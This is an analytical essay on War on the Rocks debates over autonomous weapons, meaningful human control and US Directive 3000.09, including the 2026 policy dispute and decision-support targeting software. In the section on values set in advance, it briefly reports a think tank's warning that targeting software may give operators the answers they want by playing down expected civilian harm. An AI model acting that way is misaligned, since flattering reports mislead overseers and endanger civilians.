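# War on the Rocks on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

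## What is War on the Rocks, and what is the argument about autonomous weapons?

War on the Rocks is an American website and podcast publisher that covers strategy, defense and foreign affairs. Most of its writers are officers, officials and scholars of war. Since at least 2015 they have argued there about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Supporters point out that machines decide faster than people and can keep fighting when an enemy jams the link to an operator. Opponents fear that machines will kill the wrong people and that nobody will be held responsible, and a coalition of campaign groups wants a ban. Much of the debate is about the narrower question of which decisions about force a person has to make, and how close to the moment of attack.

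### The outlet and its writers

Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks in 2013. *Ryan Evans on 10 Years of War on the Rocks* (Zelikow and Evans, 2023) is an interview about the site's origins that marked its first decade. Evans has worked at think tanks in Washington and London and, according to the site's *Ryan Evans* page, in Afghanistan as a US Army civilian attached to a British-led task force. On the *About* page, the editors say that experience sets the outlet apart. They promise not to impose conclusions on authors, but they start from the view that fear, honor and interest drive relations between states.

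War on the Rocks publishes commentary, not news reporting. Contributors normally need military service, a government career or peer-reviewed publications, though long work abroad, including for a non-governmental organization or as a journalist, can also qualify them. According to the site's *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, the editors reject about 95 percent of pitches and submissions, and they often send articles to outside experts for review. The site's readers, most of them in the United States, range from enlisted soldiers to admirals and cabinet secretaries, and include students and professors.

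War on the Rocks now has several podcasts besides the original, which Evans, in *War on the Rocks*, presents as talks over drinks with security insiders. The outlet's *Members Archives* for August 2026 list The Warcast, The Insider and Airman Pulse. In June 2025 the outlet added Cogs of War, a section on defense technology and industry with its own podcast. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, pays for the section, but Evans (2025) wrote in *Introducing Cogs of War* that the outlet keeps "ultimate editorial control". The section invites investors, company leaders, officials and servicemembers to write. A year later, in *Cogs of War Turns One*, its executive editor, the former naval officer Jonathan Panter (2026), acknowledged early worries that it might promote narrow interests but said it had proved independent. He counted startup founders and executives of the biggest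 defense contractors among its authors. Because Panter was judging his own publication, readers still have to check who employs each author.

Articles chosen this way are good evidence of the arguments that people with military and government experience will make in public, and of how they understand rules they have worked under. They are poor evidence of how many people hold a given view, because nobody drew a sample and the editors tell authors to prescribe as well as describe, which favors firm positions over doubt. Serving officers usually add that they speak only for themselves, and nobody with a security clearance may draw on classified programs. *"Drone Ethics" and the Civil-Military Gap* (Chapa 2017), an article for the site about piloted drones, opened with a line from the writer Jon Meacham: "Those who knew all were not talking much". The entry requirements also reduce the number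 of articles from other groups with a stake in the matter. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016), published in a journal of the arms-control community, recounted that more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter in 2015 against a military AI arms race. A reader who knew only War on the Rocks could easily underestimate how common that view was among the people who build the technology.

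### Weapons, loops and software

The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that governments have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. The American debate relies heavily on the US Defense Department's definition. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, notes that the 2023 version drops "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so little changed. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or kinds of target, that a human operator has selected.

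A homing torpedo can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether its crew chose the target. Navies have used such torpedoes since the Second World War, and Scharre and Horowitz (2014), in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asked whether they too are "killer robots". If a submarine's crew hears a ship, judges it hostile and fires, the torpedo is semi-autonomous, because the crew chose the ship even though the torpedo steers itself toward the noise. The torpedo is autonomous, even if the hardware is the same, when the crew has found no ship and sends it to search a wide stretch of sea and attack whatever matches the sounds in its memory. The phrase "kinds of target" leaves some cases unclear, since a crew that tells the torpedo to attack only destroyers has made some of the selection itself.

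Soldiers and engineers often describe the same differences by asking where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the terms for the site's readers in February 2015. Give the torpedo a long wire back to the submarine:

- With a human in the loop, the torpedo finds a ship, reports it and waits until the crew approves the attack.
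- With a human on the loop, the torpedo chooses and attacks by itself while the crew watches and can call it off.
- With the human out of the loop, the wire has gone and the crew can no longer intervene.

US policy classes both the second and third arrangements as autonomous weapon systems, and the difference between them can be small in practice. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* gives the example of a missile-defense battery that must fire faster than a person can react, so its operator cannot approve each shot and can only stop later ones.

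A machine can be autonomous without being intelligent. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) argued that people use "autonomy" to mean three separate things: the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs. He observed that a mine and a toaster both run on simple switches with no human in the loop, but the mine is more dangerous because of its task. He therefore called "full autonomy" a meaningless term unless the speaker names the function. *Secret Agent Man*, another early War on the Rocks article, similarly argued that a few lines of code can run unattended without being intelligent in any sense.

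Writers kept using the terms inconsistently despite this advice. In *Intervention and the Looming Choices of Autonomous Warfighting* (2016), Jules Hurst, an Army reserve officer, imagined "smart mines" that would identify enemy ships and launch torpedoes at them unaided. Hurst classed them as semi-autonomous, although under the US definition a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is autonomous. Ten years later, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still complained that people routinely conflate the categories.

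Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets for people to act on, but do not carry out attacks. A program that sorts the submarine's sonar contacts and marks one as a probable enemy is such a system; the crew still decides whether to fire, and at what. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Some analysts think that boundary is out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for treating the software-run chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. The worry behind such proposals is that if the crew always fires at whatever the program marks, the program has in effect chosen the target, even if it is not formally classed as a weapon.

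### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-governmental organization, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in a 2013 report on UK policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit that report with the first use. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two Italian academics in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, trace the expression to a work on robotic warfare from 2001–02, but agree that Article 36 put it at the center of discussion. The group asked that people planning an attack have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects, that a human operator start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the result.

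By May 2014, when states held their first talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this partly to the phrase's vagueness. Governments with different aims could adopt the same words, and delegates could set aside the old question of where automation ends and autonomy begins and ask instead what people ought to do.

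Supporters of meaningful human control want it to secure lawful attacks, accountability and human dignity. The legal concern is that a machine may fail to tell civilians from combatants, or to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, as international humanitarian law requires. Software trained on data can also make bizarre mistakes that a person would catch at once. Accountability is a concern because, after a wrongful strike, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the official who reviewed the weapon could each claim that their role was limited and the machine unpredictable. A war-crimes conviction generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and prosecutors might find none of these in any one person. Supporters who appeal to dignity object even to a flawless machine, because they believe only a moral agent, a being that can answer for its choices, should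 decide to take a human life.

The shared phrase "meaningful human control" has hidden a disagreement about its legal force. Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre described two schools. One treats human control as a principle of design and use that helps armies obey existing law, while the other treats it as an additional rule, equal in rank to the duty to spare civilians. A weapon that met every existing legal duty but lacked adequate human control would be lawful for the first school and unlawful for the second.

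Proposals also differ on when humans must exercise control. The Dutch government placed that control in the planning of an attack, when commanders choose targets and means. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive for a weapon that searches for targets of opportunity among civilians. But they think requiring human approval of every shot is too strict for defenses against incoming rockets, which must fire within seconds. They propose a strict default in which a person chooses each target, sometimes from a list that software suggests. States would agree on written exceptions for particular missions and places. A weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation would never meet their standard.

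Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, doubts that Article 36's three elements add up to a distinct standard. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she objects that the law already requires attackers to gather information, and that accountability after an attack doesn't change how the weapon behaves during it. She grants that the remaining element, a positive action by a human, would be real control, but says it gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. She also looks for control earlier, among the engineers who set the machine's limits and the planners who decide whether to send it to a city or an empty desert. An operator whose screen says a target is 95 percent likely to be hostile, she adds, may act differently from one whose screen gives a 5 percent chance that it is not. If the display can sway the decision that much, requiring a human to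 press a button is weak evidence of control.

Horowitz and Scharre feared that "meaningful human control" would become an empty catchphrase without a definition. They proposed that control is meaningful when operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and are trained to use a weapon that has been properly designed and tested. They applied this definition to a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers but, in their view, still has meaningful control. A definition that excluded this case would also rule out much of modern air combat.

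The United States uses a different phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment before launch, when they decide where and when to use a weapon, and no one has to supervise the weapon continuously afterward.

### The exchange of August 2016

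The early argument on War on the Rocks was largely among soldiers, about whether American policy restricted them too much. It began in the summer of 2016 with *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, by a retired Army colonel, a serving Army colonel and a professor at the Army War College. Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016) argued that victory in future wars would require robots that kill without a human in the loop. They reasoned from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is safest for themselves and both end up worse off. Two rival states would each prefer that people on both sides keep control of lethal robots, but a state that holds back alone faces an enemy whose machines decide faster and need no radio link. Fearing that, both build autonomous weapons. The three wanted Washington to revise Directive 3000.09, which they read as confining fully autonomous systems to non-lethal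 force, and to acquire a working capability of its own. But they accepted that such weapons must obey the law of war, and they worried that greater complexity would make loss of control more likely.

Kevin Schieman, a strategic plans and policy officer in the US Army, replied within a week. In *Killer Robots*, Schieman (2016) first objected that his opponents had misread the directive. It allows lethal autonomous weapons after extra review by senior Pentagon officials, and the secretary of defense may waive most of the requirements in an urgent case. His opponents had mistaken a list of what may skip the extra review for a list of everything permitted. He was right about this, and it removes the main support for their claim that policy forbade what they wanted.

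His moral argument was that if military force is only a matter of power, nothing in principle separates the US military from the forces of a corrupt government or a violent criminal organization, and the professional ethic of American officers collapses. He added that even if authoritarian states did develop weapons more easily than democracies, few Americans would conclude that they should give up democracy, so a military advantage cannot by itself justify giving up the law of war. This is a stronger objection to the tone of the first article, which mocked "self-important" legal and ethical constraints, than to its proposals, which kept the law of war in place.

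Schieman also thought the threat was exaggerated. He argued that feared weapons usually turn out less formidable than their reputation, and that the great exception, the nuclear bomb, is a reason for caution. The first article had opened by imagining Russian robot battalions facing American troops in 2018, but none appeared that year. Schieman saw no clear advantage for fully autonomous weapons over semi-autonomous or supervised ones in the foreseeable future, because enemies could corrupt them by cyber or electronic attack and because machines were still poor at acting on a commander's intent. He did not answer one of his opponents' better points, which is that electronic attack also cuts the link between a supervised weapon and its supervisor. Armies want autonomous weapons in large part because they can operate without that link.

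The officer who defended ethical limits argued that the United States was held back by procurement too slow for the technology and a shortage of ideas about how to use it. He wanted Washington to stay active at the United Nations and to offer the directive as a basis for international norms. He was not asking for a ban, and he invoked the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Meaningful human control" came up in the exchange only when Brecher and his co-authors quoted a UN-sponsored report as an example of the outside pressure they wanted Washington to resist.

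## What does US policy require, and why does it avoid the phrase "meaningful human control"?

US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the directive never defines, and two extra reviews for some autonomous weapons. It bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. American officials have rejected "meaningful human control" because they think it implies closer supervision than many weapons already in service receive.

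### Which weapons the directive covers

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted it, according to his think tank, which published his commentary on the revised version, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

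Under the glossary's definition, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular flotilla. Selecting a class or model of target is not enough, so the torpedo whose crew sets it to attack only destroyers is autonomous. The common description of semi-autonomous weapons as attacking "kinds of target" chosen by a person is therefore too loose. A missile that finds its target only after launch can still be semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

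Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

"Supervised" means that an operator can step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The three exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to attacks on objects, such as incoming missiles or drones. An autonomous weapon meant to attack people needs senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it.

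### The two reviews

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review the design and plans to check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise judgment, and that the weapon will keep its attacks within a time and area that match their intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, that a testing plan exists, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment.

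The review before fielding requires evidence, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official. By then, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to fool it. Operators must have training and displays they can understand, the legal review must be complete, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behavior. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

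The directive calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, but it doesn't specify a figure. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews and their criteria if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of such waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

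Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are in practice. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still largely silent nearly three years later, DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

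### What changed in 2023

The January 2023 reissue added procedures more than rules. It set up a working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff, who support the reviewers and can tell a military service whether its weapon needs senior review. It also added a flowchart for deciding the same question. Finally, it tied weapons that use AI to the department's 2020 ethical principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In practice, "governable" means that people can switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended.

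The reissued directive kept the standard of human judgment and the two-stage review. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the reissue was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributed the update to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a changed security environment.

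### Horowitz's three myths

Horowitz returned to the directive in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), published on War on the Rocks in May 2025, after he had gone back to the University of Pennsylvania. His office had rewritten the policy, so he was defending its work, but he also knew what the drafters had intended. He complained that officials and think tanks kept citing a requirement that did not exist. Before the rewrite, he recalled, campaigners seemed to imagine the Pentagon "stockpiling killer robots in the basement", while many people inside it believed that such weapons were forbidden. The reissue had not ended the confusion, and he thought that fear of bureaucracy was now holding back technically feasible weapons. He worried most about a war in the Indo-Pacific in which American forces could not rely on their communications.

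The easiest of Horowitz's three myths to refute is that the directive prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, because the text contains no such ban. A weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail its legal review, whether or not it was autonomous. Horowitz described the review criteria as a simple checklist drawn from existing rules.

He called the supposed requirement for a human in the loop perhaps the most pernicious myth. The drafters deliberately left the phrase out and instead required an informed human decision, for which somebody is accountable, before the use of force. "Loop" language, he argued, suggests that a person watches over each weapon continuously, which is not true even of many conventional weapons. It also confuses two levels of command. Someone always approves the mission and sends the force, but a human need not be involved when a weapon picks its target. He wanted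 officials to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of saying "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

The last myth is that the policy restricts research, prototyping and experiments. Horowitz answered that nothing in the directive regulates them, because the earliest senior review comes when a weapon is about to enter the acquisition system. He is right about the timing but overstates the freedom, because the directive also applies to design and testing and counts some prototypes as fielded once they go into operational use. A service that sends an experimental autonomous weapon to a war zone therefore can't avoid the second review by calling it a prototype.

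Horowitz's objection to "meaningful human control" follows from his objection to loops. He wrote that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. He recalled that a senior Air Force official had nonetheless promised meaningful human control over the use of force, which Horowitz distinguished from control of an individual weapon.

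The objection holds against only some versions of the standard. Ten years earlier, Horowitz and Scharre had themselves proposed a definition that a pilot firing beyond visual range could satisfy. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, under which a person chooses each target, would also allow a guided missile fired at a chosen aircraft. It would exclude weapons that choose among targets after launch, which Horowitz wants to keep available. Strict versions of the phrase therefore pose more difficulty for American policy on future weapons than on existing ones.

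### Five cases

Horowitz worked through examples to show where the human judgment comes in.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than the operator can track, they can switch it to an automatic mode that engages the threats faster than a human could. Horowitz finds human judgment at two levels, because a commander has authorized the gun's use and an operator has decided to turn on the automatic mode. The Phalanx needs no senior review because it is a defensive system.

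Horowitz next imagined an air-to-air missile with AI-enabled targeting, fired where communications are jammed. A commander has authorized force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with computer vision and can't be recalled. He compared it with the radar-guided AIM-120 already in service and said the difference was a smarter seeker. That comparison leaves out the distinction that applied to the torpedo. However smart its seeker is, the missile is autonomous only if it, not the pilot, selects the aircraft to attack.

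The Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft to fly alongside piloted jets, with the human pilot overseeing the use of force. Horowitz's "harder case" was a second generation of these aircraft, authorized to hunt enemy bombers in an active war zone and fire on each one they identify. The software would have passed the Pentagon's tests, and the commander who approved the mission would be accountable for the result.

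He thought an autonomous tank would be even harder, because it could meet many different situations and targets on the ground. He expected such a tank to have narrow missions and a good deal of human oversight unless AI advanced greatly. His rule of thumb was that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without reducing human accountability.

Nuclear weapons were the exception. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Horowitz thought the wording awkward but defensible, given how destructive these weapons are.

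### Can a commander judge a target that nobody has seen?

The human decision is further removed from the attack with the missile than with the Phalanx, and further still with the uncrewed aircraft. The Phalanx operator knows that missiles are coming before turning on the automatic mode. The officer who sends out uncrewed aircraft to hunt bombers approves a rule, "attack enemy bombers here during this mission", and may not learn of a particular target until after it has been hit.

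Approving a rule for attacking bombers is close to approving each attack. An enemy bomber in a war zone is a lawful target almost whatever it is doing, so a human review before each attack would add little beyond checking that the machine has identified the bomber correctly, and testers can measure how often it does. Approving a rule for attacking people is much less like approving each attack. A soldier who surrenders or lies wounded becomes protected from attack, and a civilian can be attacked only while taking a direct part in the fighting. These facts may arise after launch, and no commander can judge them in advance. Horowitz concedes much of this when he says it is easier to imagine proving a weapon that attacks ships and planes than one that decides unaided whether an individual is a combatant.

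How long an authorization stays sound also depends on how far and how long the weapon roams. A commander who has studied a patch of open sea can be fairly sure that it will look the same in an hour, but nobody can be that sure about a port city over a week. The directive's limits on time and area are therefore important for making judgment before launch real, but the directive requires only that they match the commander's own intentions and sets no maximum. Horowitz's assurance that the commander remains accountable does not fill this gap, because a commander can be accountable for a bad attack without having known enough to prevent it.

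Combat experience supports Horowitz's caution about tanks, but it also shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee the right outcome. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, written for the Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) recalled leading a Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, and he authorized fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that software computes probabilities and cannot judge intent in a crowded street. Horowitz treats the problem as a limit of current technology, whereas Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not solve it. Yet Ramos's own mistake was a human one, and he allows that software flagging contradictions between his sources might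 have changed the outcome. He wants machines to inform such decisions but people to make them.

In February 2023 Human Rights Watch objected to the policy as a whole. It granted that the new directive showed the department was serious about having procedures, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. Both sides largely agree on what the text does. Horowitz's central defense is that the directive collects requirements every weapon must already meet, and so places no undue burden on the services. That is reassuring if machines that select their own targets pose no new kind of problem, but if they do, the defense concedes the critics' point, because ordinary requirements with extra signatures don't address the new problem. The refusal to name the weapons reviewed also makes his side's case harder to accept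 on trust.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In 2026 the argument moved from what the directive meant to whether it should survive in its present form. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on military AI that ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions against military use of them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Its restriction on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so the dispute was partly over whether a supplier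 may impose a limit that the government has chosen not to impose on itself.

Trump took the government's side of that question on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. It also orders the secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, whereas the rule Horowitz described requires the department to review its directives only every ten years.

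The memorandum does not mention "human judgment". It says America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight, and calls for American systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this is a stricter test than Horowitz's, because nobody can correct a missile that cannot be called back. The memorandum may instead mean control over a type of system across its service life, which would be a much weaker requirement. An updated directive would have to specify which meaning applies.

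Members of Congress reacted within days. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill that would write the 2023 policy into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Senate committee's bill stressed human judgment and responsibility but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee wanted to extend the directive to mission planning because it was concerned about software that draws up target lists (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

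### Review during development

Nathan Wood and Jesse Hamilton (2026) thought the call for less red tape missed a technical problem. *Winning by the Rules*, their September article in Cogs of War, pointed out that armies gain from retraining a fielded model on fresh battlefield data. But even a small change to the data or the training process can alter the model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace, so testers have to test it again. Testing can take longer than the developer needs to build the next version. If testers find a fault only when the weapon is ready for use, engineers have to fix it and redo everything they have since built on top of it.

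Reducing paperwork does not make a model easier to test, so Wood and Hamilton proposed that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms to comment on designs as they develop. Companies could choose whether to consult the advisers, who would have no oversight power. The same evidence would be used for the weapon's legal review, its testing and the senior review under Directive 3000.09, where Wood and Hamilton thought time pressure was greatest.

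The proposal addresses a real tension in the directive, which calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly but requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially. The directive does not say how much retraining counts as substantial, and advisers inside a firm could warn early that a change is likely to need review. But the advice is voluntary, and the firms that most need it may be the least likely to ask. An adviser who has helped to shape a weapon is also badly placed to judge it, so the plan is safe only if separate officials keep the final decision.

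Trump's 90-day deadline passed on September 3. Almost three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 reviews as in force, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement by early December. It is therefore unknown whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will remain.

The department has meanwhile gone ahead with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs together. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", some of which may need legislation. The 2023 directive binds every combatant command that uses autonomous weapons, but Special Operations Command is the only one it names among the organizations that develop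 them and submit them for review. If the new command is to develop weapons as well as use them, the revised directive will have to specify who submits them for review.

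## Which decisions did contributors want people to keep?

Contributors to War on the Rocks mostly wanted people to decide how many lives a military gain is worth and whether a lawful attack is wise, though many would let machines do much of the searching and calculating. They disagreed about whether a commander can make those decisions in advance and about how much is left to decide once software has chosen which options the commander sees, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle either question.

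### Four steps in a decision

Three Air Force officers made the most exact proposal. Brad DeWees and Chris Umphres, an F-35 pilot, were majors with Harvard doctorates in decision science, and Maddy Tung was a second lieutenant studying at Oxford. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, thought it a mistake to ask whether people or algorithms should make life-and-death choices. A choice consists of several steps, and the military can give some of them to machines and keep the rest. Their example was a pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system:

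1. She lists her alternatives. She can attack from long range, which is safer, or from close range, which is more likely to succeed.
2. She defines the possible outcomes. She destroys the missile system or fails, and she survives or dies, which makes four combinations.
3. She estimates how likely each outcome is under each alternative.
4. She weighs values, deciding how much destroying the system is worth compared with her own life and the lives of enemy fighters and bystanders.

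The remaining steps are to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each alternative, and choose the alternative with the highest total. A machine has to calculate this way, though real pilots do not in the cockpit.

DeWees and colleagues wanted machines to lead on the first three steps, with occasional human help. Machines can explore more options than a person would think of. People also judge probability poorly because they rely on how easily examples come to mind, and most cannot combine even two conditional probabilities correctly. They thought humans should correct an algorithm when its training data are unrepresentative, but only at the margins. They wanted people alone to weigh values, because this means placing a value on both a life and a military objective.

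To illustrate that weighing, they imagined a commander who assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without losing any jets scores 1,000. Destroying two carriers but losing two jets also scores 1,000, so she should be indifferent between the two results. If she strongly prefers one, she has to change the points because they do not match her values.

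Some invented probabilities show how the points would drive a decision. Suppose a long-range attack has a 0.5 chance of sinking the carrier and a 0.1 chance of losing the jet, while a close attack has a 0.8 chance of sinking the carrier and a 0.5 chance of losing the jet. With the officers' points, the long-range attack scores 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 450. The close attack scores 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 500 = 550, so the machine attacks from close range. A commander who cares more about her jets gets a different answer:

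| Value of a lost jet | Long-range attack | Close attack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 450 | 550 | Close |
| −750 | 425 | 425 | Either |
| −1,000 | 400 | 300 | Long-range |

The machine's estimates are the same in every row, so only the commander's valuation changes the attack. This supports the officers' claim that whoever sets the values keeps real control.

But the estimates can change the attack just as easily. If losing a jet scores −500, the close attack stops being the better choice once the chance of losing the jet rises above 0.7. If the software reports 0.5 when the true chance is 0.8, the commander gets an attack that her own values would have ruled out, and she can't detect the error from the score. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that such software may give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down expected civilian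 harm that would complicate the mission. DeWees and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wanted developers to prove that the lists and estimates were not biased toward "wanton destruction", and admitted that the technology had a long way to go.

### Values set in advance

The officers added that commanders could build their values into the software beforehand, so the software could act at machine speed. Subordinates, and perhaps autonomous machines, could then act in a commander's absence and follow her wishes more closely than even the best-written rules of engagement would allow. Horowitz likewise thinks it is enough for a person to authorize force before launch, but the officers would also require that person to put the trade-off in writing, for instance by telling a pilot that she has a 12 percent chance of dying and that the target is worth it. This record would make it much harder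 to blame the software afterward.

Whether it also gives the commander control depends on how much the situation changes after she sets the numbers. Suppose she starts the day with twenty jets and sets the value of losing one at −500. By evening she has only four, which she needs to protect her own ships, and she would now set that value at −1,000. If she can still reach the software, she changes the number and the software switches to long-range attacks. If the enemy has jammed the link, the software keeps sending jets in close because the value is still −500. DeWees and colleagues insisted that commanders must be able to adjust the values, but did not explain what should happen when they cannot reach the software.

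The commander could have foreseen this problem and written a rule that makes each jet more valuable as the number falls, but she could not have written one for a change she had not imagined, such as a ceasefire or a carrier that has just taken hundreds of shipwrecked civilians on board. Points also cannot capture some duties, since attacking a crew that has surrendered is unlawful no matter how many points the attack is worth. Programmers can forbid such attacks, but the machine must then recognize a surrender, and the officers' scheme leaves that kind of estimate to it.

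Political consequences are even harder to specify in advance. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wrote about decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. He drew on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser answers "should we?" A lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying an army with intelligence. Summers argued that no fixed rule can resolve these questions because the answers change with events. A commander could enter a negative score for offending an ally, but the right number might change overnight because of negotiations that the targeting software does not track.

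Summers pointed to the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026, in which the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritize targets at a pace he said would have been inconceivable five years earlier. The software company Palantir built the system, which ran Anthropic's Claude. Summers argued that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a human decision, whereas AI makes the decision itself, faster than anyone can question it. This overstates what decision-support systems do in general, since a person can still refuse the recommendation, but it is accurate when the person has time only to agree.

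He accepted that Western armies cannot select targets at machine speed under their present form of oversight. He wanted them to redesign that oversight, partly by using the same technology to improve it, and he wanted allied governments to agree now on which judgments humans should keep making. Agreement will be harder once each army has built its staff and procedures around the software.

### Options that never reach the commander

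DeWees and colleagues called listing alternatives an "unobjectionable" job for a machine. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, thinks commanders can lose their judgment at that step. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguished this from automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too much. A commander with automation bias sees several targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommends it. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

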